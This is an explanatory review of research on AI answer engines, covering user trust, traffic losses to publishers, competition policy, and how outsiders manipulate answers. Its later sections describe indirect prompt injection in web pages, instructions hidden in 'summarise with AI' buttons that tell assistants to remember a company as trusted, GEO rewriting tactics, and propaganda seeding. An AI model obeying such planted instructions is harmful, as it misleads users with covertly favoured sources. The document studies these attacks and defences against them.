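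This result is encouraging, but the test's design favoured the warning. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first query about the difficult pair, so red mostly marked wrong figures and asking a second question usually produced the right one. A real engine that assigned high confidence to a false statement would leave it unmarked or colour it green. Even with the warning, more than four in ten people chose the wrong car.

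Both experiments used models that are now very old, and neither tool had links. Their accuracy rates don't apply to today's products, and a cited page about the 4Runner might have prevented some people's mistakes. The findings about how people judge answers are probably more lasting. Participants judged an answer partly by how easily they got it, and they couldn't tell the one bad answer from the four good ones.

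Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied how links affect people's judgement of an answer when they may not open them. They showed 4,927 people, chosen to represent American adults, answers on nine subjects, including gun control and adult vaccines. Some people saw the text labelled as AI-produced, while others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was.

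People trusted the text less when they thought AI had written it. Adding references raised their trust significantly, along with their willingness to share the answer with a friend. Broken, invalid or made-up references had the same effect as genuine ones. Opening a broken link would have given readers a reason to trust the answer less, so most participants presumably took the presence of links as a sign of quality without opening them. References had a larger effect on people with less education.

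If the same happens outside an experiment, citations can make readers less safe, because a fabricated link makes the answers that most need checking seem more credible. Links are still worth keeping, because a few careful readers open them, and journalists and researchers need them to catch errors for everyone else. But a company can't claim that links protect ordinary readers without showing that ordinary readers use them.

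Li and Aral also tested coloured marking, and their results complicate those from the car experiment. Marking lowered trust in the answer whether the colours signalled low or high confidence. Red marks are meant to do this, but green marks are meant to reassure people and may instead remind them that the answer could be wrong. A company that wants people to keep using its product has a reason to leave out marks that make every answer look doubtful, even if they would help people choose the right car.

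### Shifts in opinion

Many searches concern questions with no single correct answer, where a summary may influence what people think should happen. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,004 people in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (This is a different Xu from the one who led the audit of Google's overviews.) Participants saw mock search pages on four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. Others had one, at the top or in the middle of the page, that stressed either benefits or harms.

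People's attitudes moved towards whichever side the summary took, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). The average person who read a summary about benefits would have a more favourable attitude than about 60% of the people who saw no summary, compared with 50% if the summaries had no effect. That is a small effect for one person, but it could matter if millions of people read summaries with the same slant.

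The effect on policy views was less even, and it was clear in only one direction. Summaries about harms reduced support for the related policies by 0.23 standard deviations. Summaries about benefits had no statistically significant effect on policy support (0.04) or on what people intended to do. Putting the summary at the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support.

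Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue and on those who trusted AI more. People who know little also have the most reason to search. A summary that accurately describes a danger should make people more wary, but a summary can mislead readers if it leaves out half of the evidence and they don't open the pages that contain it. The experiment used prepared pages instead of people's own searches, so the effect in daily life could be larger or smaller.

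People can also get a one-sided answer by asking a one-sided question. Chapekis and colleagues describe a concern that answer engines encourage biased searching, citing Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao's *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) among other work. Xu, Dash and colleagues mention research in which a model that expressed opinions reinforced the views its users already held. A list of links may include an opposing headline even if the reader didn't want one.

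In the Washington Post experiment, by contrast, readers who received AI answers covered a wider range of topics, the equivalent of 5.6 evenly read topics each, compared with 4.6 for the others. They also had more topics in common with one another. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence against the fear that AI search will create a "filter bubble", where people see only a narrow selection of material. But they counted every answer on the screen as read, and worked out its topics from the articles it cited. When they counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' range was no wider. The result also doesn't settle the concern about biased searching, because a person can read about many topics and see only one side of each.

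### Visits to Wikipedia

When readers don't click through to a source, that website loses visits. Wikipedia is the best place to measure this, because it publishes monthly figures on how many people reach each article from a search engine. It is also one of the sources that AI summaries cite most.

Visits rise and fall for many reasons, so *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares English articles with their German and French versions. Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. The German and French versions therefore suggest how visits to the English ones would have changed without overviews.

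Before May 2024, the average English article in the comparison with German received 4,222 visits a month from search engines. Over the rest of the year it received 3,559 a month, or 84.3% as many. The average German article went from 624 visits to 557, or 89.2% as many. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, so English articles received about 5.5% fewer visits than they would have if they had followed the German pattern. The comparison with French gives 4.8%. Each comparison covers about half a million articles.

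Xu and colleagues cite this study as finding a fall of about 15%, and others have repeated that number. The study's October 2026 version puts the fall at about 5%, which is the better figure. That is still roughly 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia each month.

The 5% is an average that includes many people who never saw an overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed overviews for only some queries. If overviews had appeared on a third of the American searches that lead to Wikipedia and cut clicks by 38%, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, English Wikipedia would have lost about 5% of its search visits. So the two studies are compatible, although nobody knows what share of those searches had an overview.

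The estimate is valid only if English and German traffic would have moved in parallel had Google changed nothing. Agarwal and Sen point out that this kind of comparison can't rule out other events that affected English readers at the same time. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran several checks and found no sign of a relative decline in English traffic before May 2024. But their result would no longer be secure if the trends had later diverged by more than about 40% of the largest monthly change seen before then, which is not a wide margin. They also made a comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period and found a fall of 16.5%, but they treat it only as support for the direction of the effect because the Japanese audience is so different.

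Wikipedia carries no advertising, so it doesn't lose money directly from each missing visit. But it depends on volunteers, and earlier research suggests that people have more incentive to write and maintain articles that have more readers. Not every site loses. Another study that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after overviews arrived. Reddit seldom ranked at the top of ordinary results, so it had fewer clicks to lose than Wikipedia, and overviews often cite it.

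### Publishers' losses

News and reference sites that depend on advertising or subscriptions have more at stake. Xu and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association for premium publishers, which found that visits from Google search had fallen by a median of 10% from the year before. Twice as many publishers reported falls as reported gains. The association represents companies that want payment from Google, and the survey covered only eight weeks, but the decline is consistent with the experiments.

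Some publishers have lost far more traffic, and overviews can't account for all of the losses. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Overviews launched more than two years into that period. ChatGPT, changes in Google's rankings and a declining appetite for news could also have contributed. Vox Media, which began selling parts of its business in May 2026, blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

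The same article reports the research firm SparkToro's estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. That figure doesn't measure lost visits, because in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of searches by people who never saw an overview also ended without a click.

When a reader doesn't visit a publisher's page, the publisher loses the advertising revenue and a reader who may have come back, signed up for a newsletter or eventually subscribed. Publishers also learn from visits what people want to read. Overviews had no measurable effect on clicks on Google's own adverts, although the experiment was too small to detect a slight change.

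### Competition authorities

Publishers can't easily refuse to take part in AI Overviews, because most of them need to appear in Google's ordinary results. This has led competition authorities to act. In 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI was anticompetitive. In early 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed measures on Google search that would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews.

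Google announced new controls for website owners in 2026, but Xu and colleagues argue that publishers still can't meaningfully opt out without consequences. In June the trade publication Digiday called Google's opt-out a choice that publishers "can't safely use". One fear is that a site that withdraws from overviews will eventually rank lower in ordinary results too. Agarwal and Sen consider this possible but don't know whether it happens.

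Their experiment also suggests that an opt-out would do little for traffic even if Google never punished sites for using it. If a recipe site withdraws its pages, Google can write much the same answer from another recipe site, and that answer will still appear above the first site's link and take most of the attention. The first site gives up the few clicks that citations bring and regains hardly any of those it lost to the overview. An opt-out gives publishers a say in how Google uses their work, which is valuable in itself, but it would restore visits only if so many sites withdrew that Google stopped showing an overview for the query.

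Agarwal and Sen think making the source links much more prominent could help, and so might changing where the answer appears, since overviews lower on the page displaced no clicks in their data. Either change would also make it easier for readers to check an answer. Payment is another possibility. A fee for each citation would compensate publishers for some lost advertising but wouldn't bring them subscribers, and licensing deals favour large companies because small sites can't bargain with Google. If the best publishers refuse to license their work, overviews will have to rely on the remaining pages.

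## How outsiders change what an answer says

Some publishers want to keep their work out of written answers, but sellers and fraudsters have reason to get theirs included. They can publish a page on a subject where the engine will find little else, rewrite a page so that the model is more likely to use it, or add text that the model will treat as an instruction. If an assistant keeps notes about its user between conversations, they can also try to add to those notes.

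### Filling a data void

In February 2026, a web page that took about 20 minutes to make falsely presented Thomas Germain as a champion hot-dog eater. It ranked technology journalists by their results at a South Dakota contest that doesn't exist, and credited Germain with eating 7.5 hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini app were repeating the text almost word for word. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

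The question was a data void, because nobody else had written about it. An ordinary search would probably also have put Germain's page near the top, but it would have shown it as a page on his own website.

The answers had changed by the time Gizmodo asked the question. Google's overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating. ChatGPT made up a ranking of four famous journalists and labelled it hypothetical. When Gizmodo pressed for real information, ChatGPT traced Germain's claim to a single misleading or humorous source. The companies may have intervened, or news coverage of the hoax may have given the engines better pages to retrieve.

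Correcting one answer does not prevent false answers about other subjects that few web pages cover. Germain had also invented some traffic police officers who were skilled with hula hoops. When Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for them while interviewing him for Scientific American, the overview described a sergeant in Portland and an officer in Miami, neither of whom exists.

One imitator, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published a page that gave her the hot-dog title, but the engine still named Germain. He suspects that his BBC article, which said the claim was untrue, and a few blog posts had given his version extra weight. If he is right, exposing a false claim can help to keep it in the answers. However, three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and all of them concerned questions that nobody had a reason to answer properly.

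Sellers rarely find a subject with so little written about it, but they can find questions that mostly other sellers have answered. Germain found that answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and gold retirement accounts came from press releases for the companies they recommended. Another answer repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies have no side effects. Many companies also publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own first. Germain mentioned a study in which ChatGPT cited a list like this in about 44% of cases when asked for the best product of some kind. States use the same gaps in coverage to spread propaganda.

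### Rewriting a page to be cited

A small company can't count on an engine to mention it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a test of 112 start-ups. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of them by name, but they appeared in only 3.3% of searches for their type of product.

Generative engine optimisation promises to help. The name comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), which presents the method as a way for website owners to keep some visibility. Rank shows how prominent a page is in a list of links, but a written answer has no ranks. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore devised a score that counts the words in an answer that cite a page and gives more weight to words near the beginning:

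visibility of a page = Σ (*w* × e^(−*k*/*n*)) ÷ *W*

The sum covers every sentence that cites the page. For each one, *w* is its number of words and *k* is its position in the answer. The answer has *n* sentences and *W* words. If a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. Aggarwal and colleagues then scale the cited pages' scores to add up to 100%.

Suppose an answer about kettles has four sentences of 20 words each and cites three pages.

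| Sentence | Page cited | Weight | Words × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.78 | 15.6 |
| 2 | B | 0.61 | 12.1 |
| 3 | B | 0.47 | 9.4 |
| 4 | C | 0.37 | 7.4 |

The last column adds up to 44.5, so page A has 35% of the visibility, B has 48% and C has 17%. Suppose C's owner rewrote the page, and the model then cited C in the first sentence and A in the last. C's share would double to 35% and A's would fall to 17%, even though the answer still had only 20 words based on C.

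For the main experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the text of Google's top five results for each query and had it write an answer with citations. They then had a model rewrite one of the five pages in nine ways. Before rewriting, the chosen page's share averaged 19.3%, close to the expected 20%. Its share rose to 27.2% with added quotations, 25.2% with added statistics, and 24.6% with added references. Stuffing the page with keywords, a common tactic in older search spam, lowered its share to 17.7%.

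The increase from 19.3% to 27.2% is the source of the widely quoted claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%". The 40% is a relative increase in the share of an answer that comes from a page the model has already received. It doesn't mean that 40% more people will visit the website. Martinez also points out that nothing strictly required the added statistics and references to be true. One page on robots at work gained 66% in visibility after the rewrite added a claim that their use had risen by a "staggering" 70%.

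When all five pages added references, the score of the page that Google had ranked fifth rose by 115%, and the score of the page it had ranked first fell by 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues welcome this as a chance for small websites to compete with large ones, but a dubious seller in fifth place would have the same chance. They also tried the methods on Perplexity, where adding quotations raised a page's score by 22%. However, they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

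*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker effects. The study tested most of the same methods and a few new ones on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, across three subject areas that involved recommending products and three that involved answering questions. It measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite. With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant improvement, and none of the three was in question answering. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, there were no significant improvements. Some rewrites had the opposite effect, such as adding statistics to pages on debating questions, which moved them down by 0.8 places on average.

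The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more than rewriting them. Putting a shop product first in the model's input raised it by 2.77 places in the answer, compared with 0.36 for the best rewriting method. Ordinary search optimisation, which tries to improve a page's rank, is therefore still worth paying for if you are a seller.

Puerto and colleagues argue that the two papers don't conflict, because an answer can give a page more words without citing it earlier. This explains part of the difference, but the score that rose by 41% in the GEO paper already took position into account, so the newer models and different documents probably matter as well.

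The gains also shrank as more sellers used the same method, and they approached zero when everyone did, since only one page can be cited first. A company that buys GEO services may get a brief advantage and then have to keep paying for them after it fades.

A rewritten page must still be retrieved before it can affect an answer, but *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most GEO research fixes the set of retrieved pages in advance. Martinez describes an exception, SAGEO Arena, which included retrieval from 171,003 documents. Rewriting the body of a page there made it about 9% less likely to be among the first 20 retrieved and 6% less likely to be cited. A rewrite can make the model more likely to use a page once it is retrieved, but also make the page a poorer match for the search.

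In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried newer tactics on the live web. They set up 450 websites, labelled as tests, that promoted invented brands of the same kind of product, and asked several engines for recommendations. Pages with shorter passages did best on most engines. Pages written to match the engine's likely rewording of the query also did well.

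In tests by Chen and colleagues, short passages accounted for more than half of the successful attacks on each of two engines. Chen and colleagues report these shares as success rates, but the shares don't measure how often the tactic worked. They also told the engines in the queries to look only at the test sites, so the fake pages never competed with real ones. The versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in the test refused to open the sites.

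Evidence that GEO brings visitors is even weaker. In one study that Martinez reviews, a website optimised some of its pages, and its total visits from ChatGPT rose to 5.7 times their previous rate. But visits to the pages it had not optimised also rose, to 3.5 times their previous rate, because ChatGPT was growing. The remaining difference could be due to chance.

### Instructions hidden in a page

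A model that receives web pages and instructions as one stream of text has to infer that the pages' owners have no authority over it. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) describes prompt injection as an attempt to blur the line between instructions and data. In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker can inject instructions without access to the conversation, by leaving them where the model will later read them. They called this indirect prompt injection.

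Researchers then measured how far injected text could change product recommendations. Some early experiments were tiny; one used ten fictitious coffee machines and promoted two of them. A larger experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues in 2024 raised products by about three places in answers from Perplexity's service for developers. They gave the engine the pages' addresses, so the result shows what an injection can do once the engine has opened a page.

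*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, describes attacks on commercial systems, including Bing and Perplexity. Martinez considers it the strongest published demonstration on such systems. In one test, the engine recommended a fictitious camera 34.0% of the time when the camera's page was honest and 59.4% of the time when the page contained an attack. Nestaas and colleagues also found that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by attacking, whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone attacks than if no one does.

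The companies have changed their products since those tests. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 6,000 cases of manipulated web content and found some more vulnerable than others. A model failed if it endorsed the content by turning it into a claim, recommendation or action that the user was supposed to trust. In a side experiment, the endorsement was a command to install software, which could do much more harm than a bad purchase.

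Chen and colleagues left prompt injection out of their live test, partly because its effect depends heavily on the exact wording. For the same reason, no single success rate means much. A company can block every injection it knows about and still be vulnerable to a new one.

### Altering an assistant's memory

Many websites now have a button for summarising the page with AI, which opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies had added an instruction to this request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Because the instruction arrives where the user normally types, the assistant may treat it as the user's own and save it for later conversations.

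Microsoft's security researchers examined 60 days of links from email traffic and found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. All of them came from real businesses, including one that sells security products. Several concerned health or finance. Free tools make the buttons very easy to add to a website, which probably explains why so many unrelated companies used them.

These numbers are counts of attempts, whether or not they worked. The true number could be much larger, since the count covers only links that passed through email. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

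A successful attempt would be hard to notice. Someone might click the button in March and ask for an accountant in May, having forgotten the page. The favoured company's website wouldn't need to rank well for that question, or even contain anything relevant to it. Only that person's answers would change, so a researcher who asked the same question from a new account would find nothing wrong. Audits that send thousands of queries without personal history can't detect it either.

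Users do have a remedy, since most assistants let them see and delete what the assistant has saved. In an ordinary search, by contrast, nobody can inspect the reasons for a page's rank. But few people are likely to check what an assistant has saved unless an answer has already made them suspicious.

### Frauds that survive a search

People often look up a stranger's name before trusting that person with money. According to the FBI, a man in Oregon and a younger accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women in four states, or roughly $50,000 per woman. The man allegedly met the women through dating apps and in some cases posed as an injured player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. The accomplice acted as his financial adviser, and they offered investments that didn't exist.

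Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the court document, his false social media posts meant that "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he was a 49ers player. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) adds that he posted screenshots of an AI Overview that described him as one of the team's receivers.

These are allegations, and they don't show that he set out to manipulate Google. He may have written the posts to convince the women and discovered the overview later. Either way, the women's check failed because it led back to the man they were checking. With ranked links, they might have noticed that the evidence came from his own profiles, or that the team's website didn't list him. But according to the document, search engines were also to blame, so a list of links may have misled some of the women too.

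False customer-service numbers are another fraud that works well in written answers. Fraudsters have long published their own telephone numbers beside the names of banks and airlines, hoping worried customers will find them. In a list of links, the number comes with a web address that may look wrong. A written answer can give the number alone, and someone locked out of a bank account will probably call it. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of cases, so it isn't clear whether answer engines have made this fraud more common.

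### Older search spam

Most of these methods have predecessors. Website owners hid text, repeated keywords and built networks of sites that linked to one another long before search engines used language models. To test whether these older methods still work, Chen and colleagues collected 1,000 spam pages that had reached Google's top 50 results for a particular query and sent the same queries to nine answer engines, three times each. The engines kept out 99.78% of the pages. The retrieval step blocked the most, stopping 98.2% of the attacks that reached it.

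This is encouraging, but the test favoured the answer engines. Chen and colleagues chose pages that had already succeeded on Google, and a page that does well in one ranking will often do badly in another. Few people would have seen a page at number 45 on Google in any case. The engines also reworded the queries, and when the researchers entered the reworded versions into Google, Google also failed to return the spam page 98% of the time. ChatGPT didn't search at all for about three-quarters of the queries, mostly because it wrongly treated the search term as a statement. Spam written for Google evidently transfers badly to answer engines, but the test is weaker evidence about spam written for the answer engines themselves.

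Search experts told Germain nearly the opposite, that the tricks now working on AI tools wouldn't have worked on older search engines. Both findings can be true. The old spam mostly tried to get irrelevant or illegal pages into results, and modern retrieval is good at rejecting irrelevant pages. Germain's page matched the query exactly. Its only fault was that it was false, which an engine that ranks pages by relevance was never designed to detect.

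The bigger change is in how the result looks to the reader. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) quotes Lily Ray, the search consultant who gave Germain the idea for his test, as telling the BBC that search is moving towards a "one true answer" world. A seller's claim may then have no visible competitors, and the engine states it confidently as its own. Featured snippets already did this to some extent, but each normally came from a single page, which was named.

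Written answers may also change who profits from spam. Much of the older spam earned money from advertisements on the page, so it needed visits. A written answer that satisfies the reader brings no visits, which hurts these spammers as well as honest publishers. It instead favors people who benefit when readers believe the answer, such as a clinic that wants patients or a fraudster who wants a phone call. Their claims are likely to do more harm than a page full of advertisements.

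### Google's spam policy

In May 2026 Google added a phrase to its spam policy to cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses", Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Before that, the policy defined spam as techniques used to deceive users or push content up the rankings. Google described the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced. Gizmodo noted that the change followed months of scrutiny of Google's AI answers, including Germain's test.

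Google uses automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers to find violations, and it can lower a site's rank or remove it from the results. Removal is a serious threat to a company that depends on Google for customers, but much less of a threat to someone who can quickly put up another site.

The policy describes some practices in detail, including hidden text, pages that show search engines different content from what visitors see, and large numbers of pages that add nothing useful. A reviewer can recognise these from the page or the site. A single, openly published false article is harder to fit into these categories. The general ban on deceiving users could cover it, but Google would first have to know that the article was false.

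Enforcement may also lag behind the rule. PPC Land points out that Google has introduced spam rules before it had systems that could apply them on a large scale. An update to its spam filters in March 2026 took less than 20 hours, and Google didn't disclose what it targeted. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the policy has made Google's answers harder to manipulate. The policy also doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Perplexity, though it might help them indirectly by discouraging people from making the pages.

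### Filtering the sources

Companies can also try to make the engine itself more resistant to manipulation. Microsoft lists defenses against injected instructions, such as filters for known attacks, a clearer separation between the user's instructions and outside content, and controls over memory. Injected instructions are an easier problem than text that has only been made more persuasive, because an honest page has little need to give a model orders.

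Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, built a two-stage defence against pages rewritten with GEO. In the systems they tested, a ranking model chooses five of ten candidate pages, and a language model writes the answer from those five. In the first stage of the defence, they retrained the ranking model on sets of three pages: an original page, a rewritten version of it and another relevant page. The model learned to rank both untouched pages above the rewritten one.

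Training of this kind could easily disturb the order of the honest pages too. To prevent this, Li and colleagues scored each page by the logarithm of the ratio of its new ranking probability to its old one. A page that falls from 20% to 5% scores about −1.4, and a page that doesn't move scores 0. The training penalises the model if the two honest pages have different scores, which discourages changes to their relative order.

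The other stage changes how the language model uses the pages it receives. Li and colleagues collected successful answers, in which the model avoided the rewritten page and still used enough of the others, along with unsuccessful ones. An AI model compared the two groups and wrote notes on how to judge sources, including warnings against being too suspicious. The engine then gives the language model these notes with every question, so the model does not need retraining.

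The table gives the results for GPT-5.5. The last column compares the use of untouched pages with their use when no page had been rewritten.

| Defence | Answers that cite the rewritten page | Use of untouched pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| A general warning about manipulated sources | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Retrained ranking model only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written notes only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
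| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

Across five models, the full defence cut the share of answers that cited the rewritten page from 50.3% to 6.2%. Use of the untouched pages rose from 87.8% to 94.1%, and the quality of the answers hardly changed. The defence also worked on four GEO methods that Li and colleagues had left out of the training. A filter for oddly worded text had almost no effect, because the rewritten pages read well.

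For GPT-5.5, the retrained ranking model alone looks like the better choice. Adding the notes halves the number of attacks that still succeed, but GPT-5.5 then uses noticeably less of the honest material. The general warning is a poor defence because it mostly makes GPT-5.5 less likely to use any source, honest or not.

A more basic problem with counting these as attacks is that the rewritten pages stayed factually consistent with the originals, so a charity that added sources and figures to its advice page could look much the same to the filter. The 94.1% covers only pages that nobody had optimised, so it doesn't measure the harm to honest authors who had optimised theirs, which could be large. If one of ten candidate pages had never been rewritten, an engine would probably cite it in more than 6% of answers. The defence may therefore leave an optimised page worse off than if its owner had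 done nothing.

### Persuasion or manipulation

Li and colleagues write that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent and not in mechanism. A filter can't see intent, so it has to rely on the page. Martinez proposes four tests that a page should pass:

- The facts and qualifications are still true after the rewrite.
- The statistics, reviews and references are genuine.
- The page informs its readers and doesn't give hidden orders to a model.
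- It discloses its commercial purpose and treats competitors fairly.

Germain's page fails because its claims are false, and the altered summary buttons fail because they contain hidden instructions. A page that adds a correct, properly sourced statistic passes. These standards are sensible for a person who has time to investigate. An engine that must answer in seconds can look for hidden instructions, but it can't call a clinic to ask whether its reviews are real.

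Nestaas and colleagues give an example of how hard it is to penalise manipulation fairly. If people often search for the best and cheapest smartphone, a shop that describes its phones in those words is likely to be recommended, whether or not the description is true. Matching the words people search for has always been a respectable technique in search optimisation. To penalise the shop fairly, the engine would have to check whether its phones are the best and cheapest.

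Martinez warns that a strict filter may also penalise small businesses that are only describing what they sell, while a lax one favours whoever can publish the most. Comparing sources avoids some of this, because the engine doesn't have to judge each page alone. One method that Martinez reviews ranks pages by how they relate to one another, and it reduced the success of some attacks by about 80%. It should work best on subjects that many independent people have written about, but it could do little about the hot-dog question, where there was nothing to compare.

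An engine could instead show whose claim it is repeating. "The clinic's own website ranks it first" is accurate even if the ranking is nonsense, and it tells readers the source, which they would have seen in a list of links. The engine would only have to recognise that the page belongs to the clinic, which is much easier than finding out which clinic is best.

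## How far state propaganda reaches the answers

A citation helps readers less when a state has disguised the source. A Russian operation called the Pravda network runs sites that look like news outlets, with names such as NATO.News-Pravda.com. Researchers have disagreed since early 2025 about how much of its material reaches people through answer engines.

### The Pravda network

Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Software copies and translates the articles, then posts them on sites for particular countries, languages or politicians. The translation is often careless. An article on the site for Taiwan calls the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", which follows the Russian spelling.

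The best-known figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is only a rough estimate. It comes from American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, an American nonprofit, counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published in 48 hours, then scaled up the average. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The sample also missed the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in a similar period. NewsGuard later presented the estimate as a count for 2024. A direct count does exist: DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* gives a total of more than 3.7 million articles, from data that the Finnish company CheckFirst collected through the sites' own software. (DFRLab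 is a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

Hardly anyone reads these articles on the network's own sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The network's Telegram channels had a median of eight subscribers. The sites have no search function, and their home pages sometimes don't scroll. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and for training language models. It called this "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model. It suggested that the network may also want to saturate the web so that people come across the material somewhere, and to make one claim seem to have many sources.

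The conclusion is plausible, but part of the argument is weak. The project dated the network to February 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, while NewsGuard dates it to April 2022. If NewsGuard is right, nobody built the network for chatbots, though its managers may have adapted it later. A cheap operation that reports its output to a funder could also publish millions of articles that nobody reads, even if it weren't trying to influence chatbots.

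Some Russian propagandists want to influence what AI systems say. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* reports on leaked documents about shaping what AI systems will later "know". Neither Dougan's statement nor the report on the documents is evidence that the method works.

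### Two audits with different results

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 of these claims, using three types of prompt for each. One was an innocent question, another assumed that the claim was true, and the third came from a pretend user who wanted to produce misinformation. Some prompts of this third kind included instructions for getting around the chatbots' safeguards. Six of the ten chatbots answered "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" as if the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine.

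Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure in April. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard's report, and three concerned well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five closely followed Pravda stories, including one that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

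| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each put eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12.4% | 8% |

The two audits' figures were much closer for how often Pravda sites appeared than for how often chatbots repeated false claims. In NewsGuard's test, 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to the network. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so the network may have influenced more than those 56 answers. But Pravda copies its claims from other Russian outlets, and a chatbot could have found them there, so the 33% rate of repeated false claims doesn't measure how often Pravda was responsible.

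Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were meant to produce misinformation, and it did not publish separate results for its three kinds of prompt. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the report, told DW that malign prompts were more likely to produce false information but that the others sometimes did too. The rate for ordinary questions was presumably below 33%, but outsiders can't tell how far below. Alyukov and colleagues also worded their question as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which invites a check that "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" does not.

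The teams also marked cautious answers differently. Suppose a chatbot writes that Ukrainian soldiers reportedly burned an effigy of Trump, but that nobody has confirmed this. NewsGuard would count this as misinformation, because it repeats the claim with only a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues would not, because they count only answers that confirm the claim. Of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim, ten described "conflicting reports" and ten called the claim unverified. Adding all 20 would raise the rate from 5% to about 10%. There may have been other cautious answers without Pravda links, but the difference in marking alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

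Timing may also have mattered. By the April test, NewsGuard's report had been public for more than six weeks, so the companies had had time to respond, and anyone searching for the claims could find articles debunking them.

NewsGuard ran a stress test, which can show that chatbots fail but gives a poor estimate of how often. The second study's questions are closer to what people would ordinarily ask, but its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, which makes them weaker evidence than if each answer had been to a different question. Copilot linked to Pravda all eight times on three of the questions and never on nine others, so changing a few questions could have changed the 8% considerably. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, yet it never cited Pravda. Neither study can show what ordinary users see, because only the companies know how often people ask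 about these topics.

### Data voids made on purpose

All 34 links to Pravda came from NewsGuard's questions or from those that matched details in Pravda stories, and none came from questions about famous claims. Alyukov and colleagues take this as support for the view that data voids explain the links better than grooming does. They argue that if the network had succeeded in grooming the models, its sites should have appeared for all kinds of questions, but they appeared where reputable outlets had written little.

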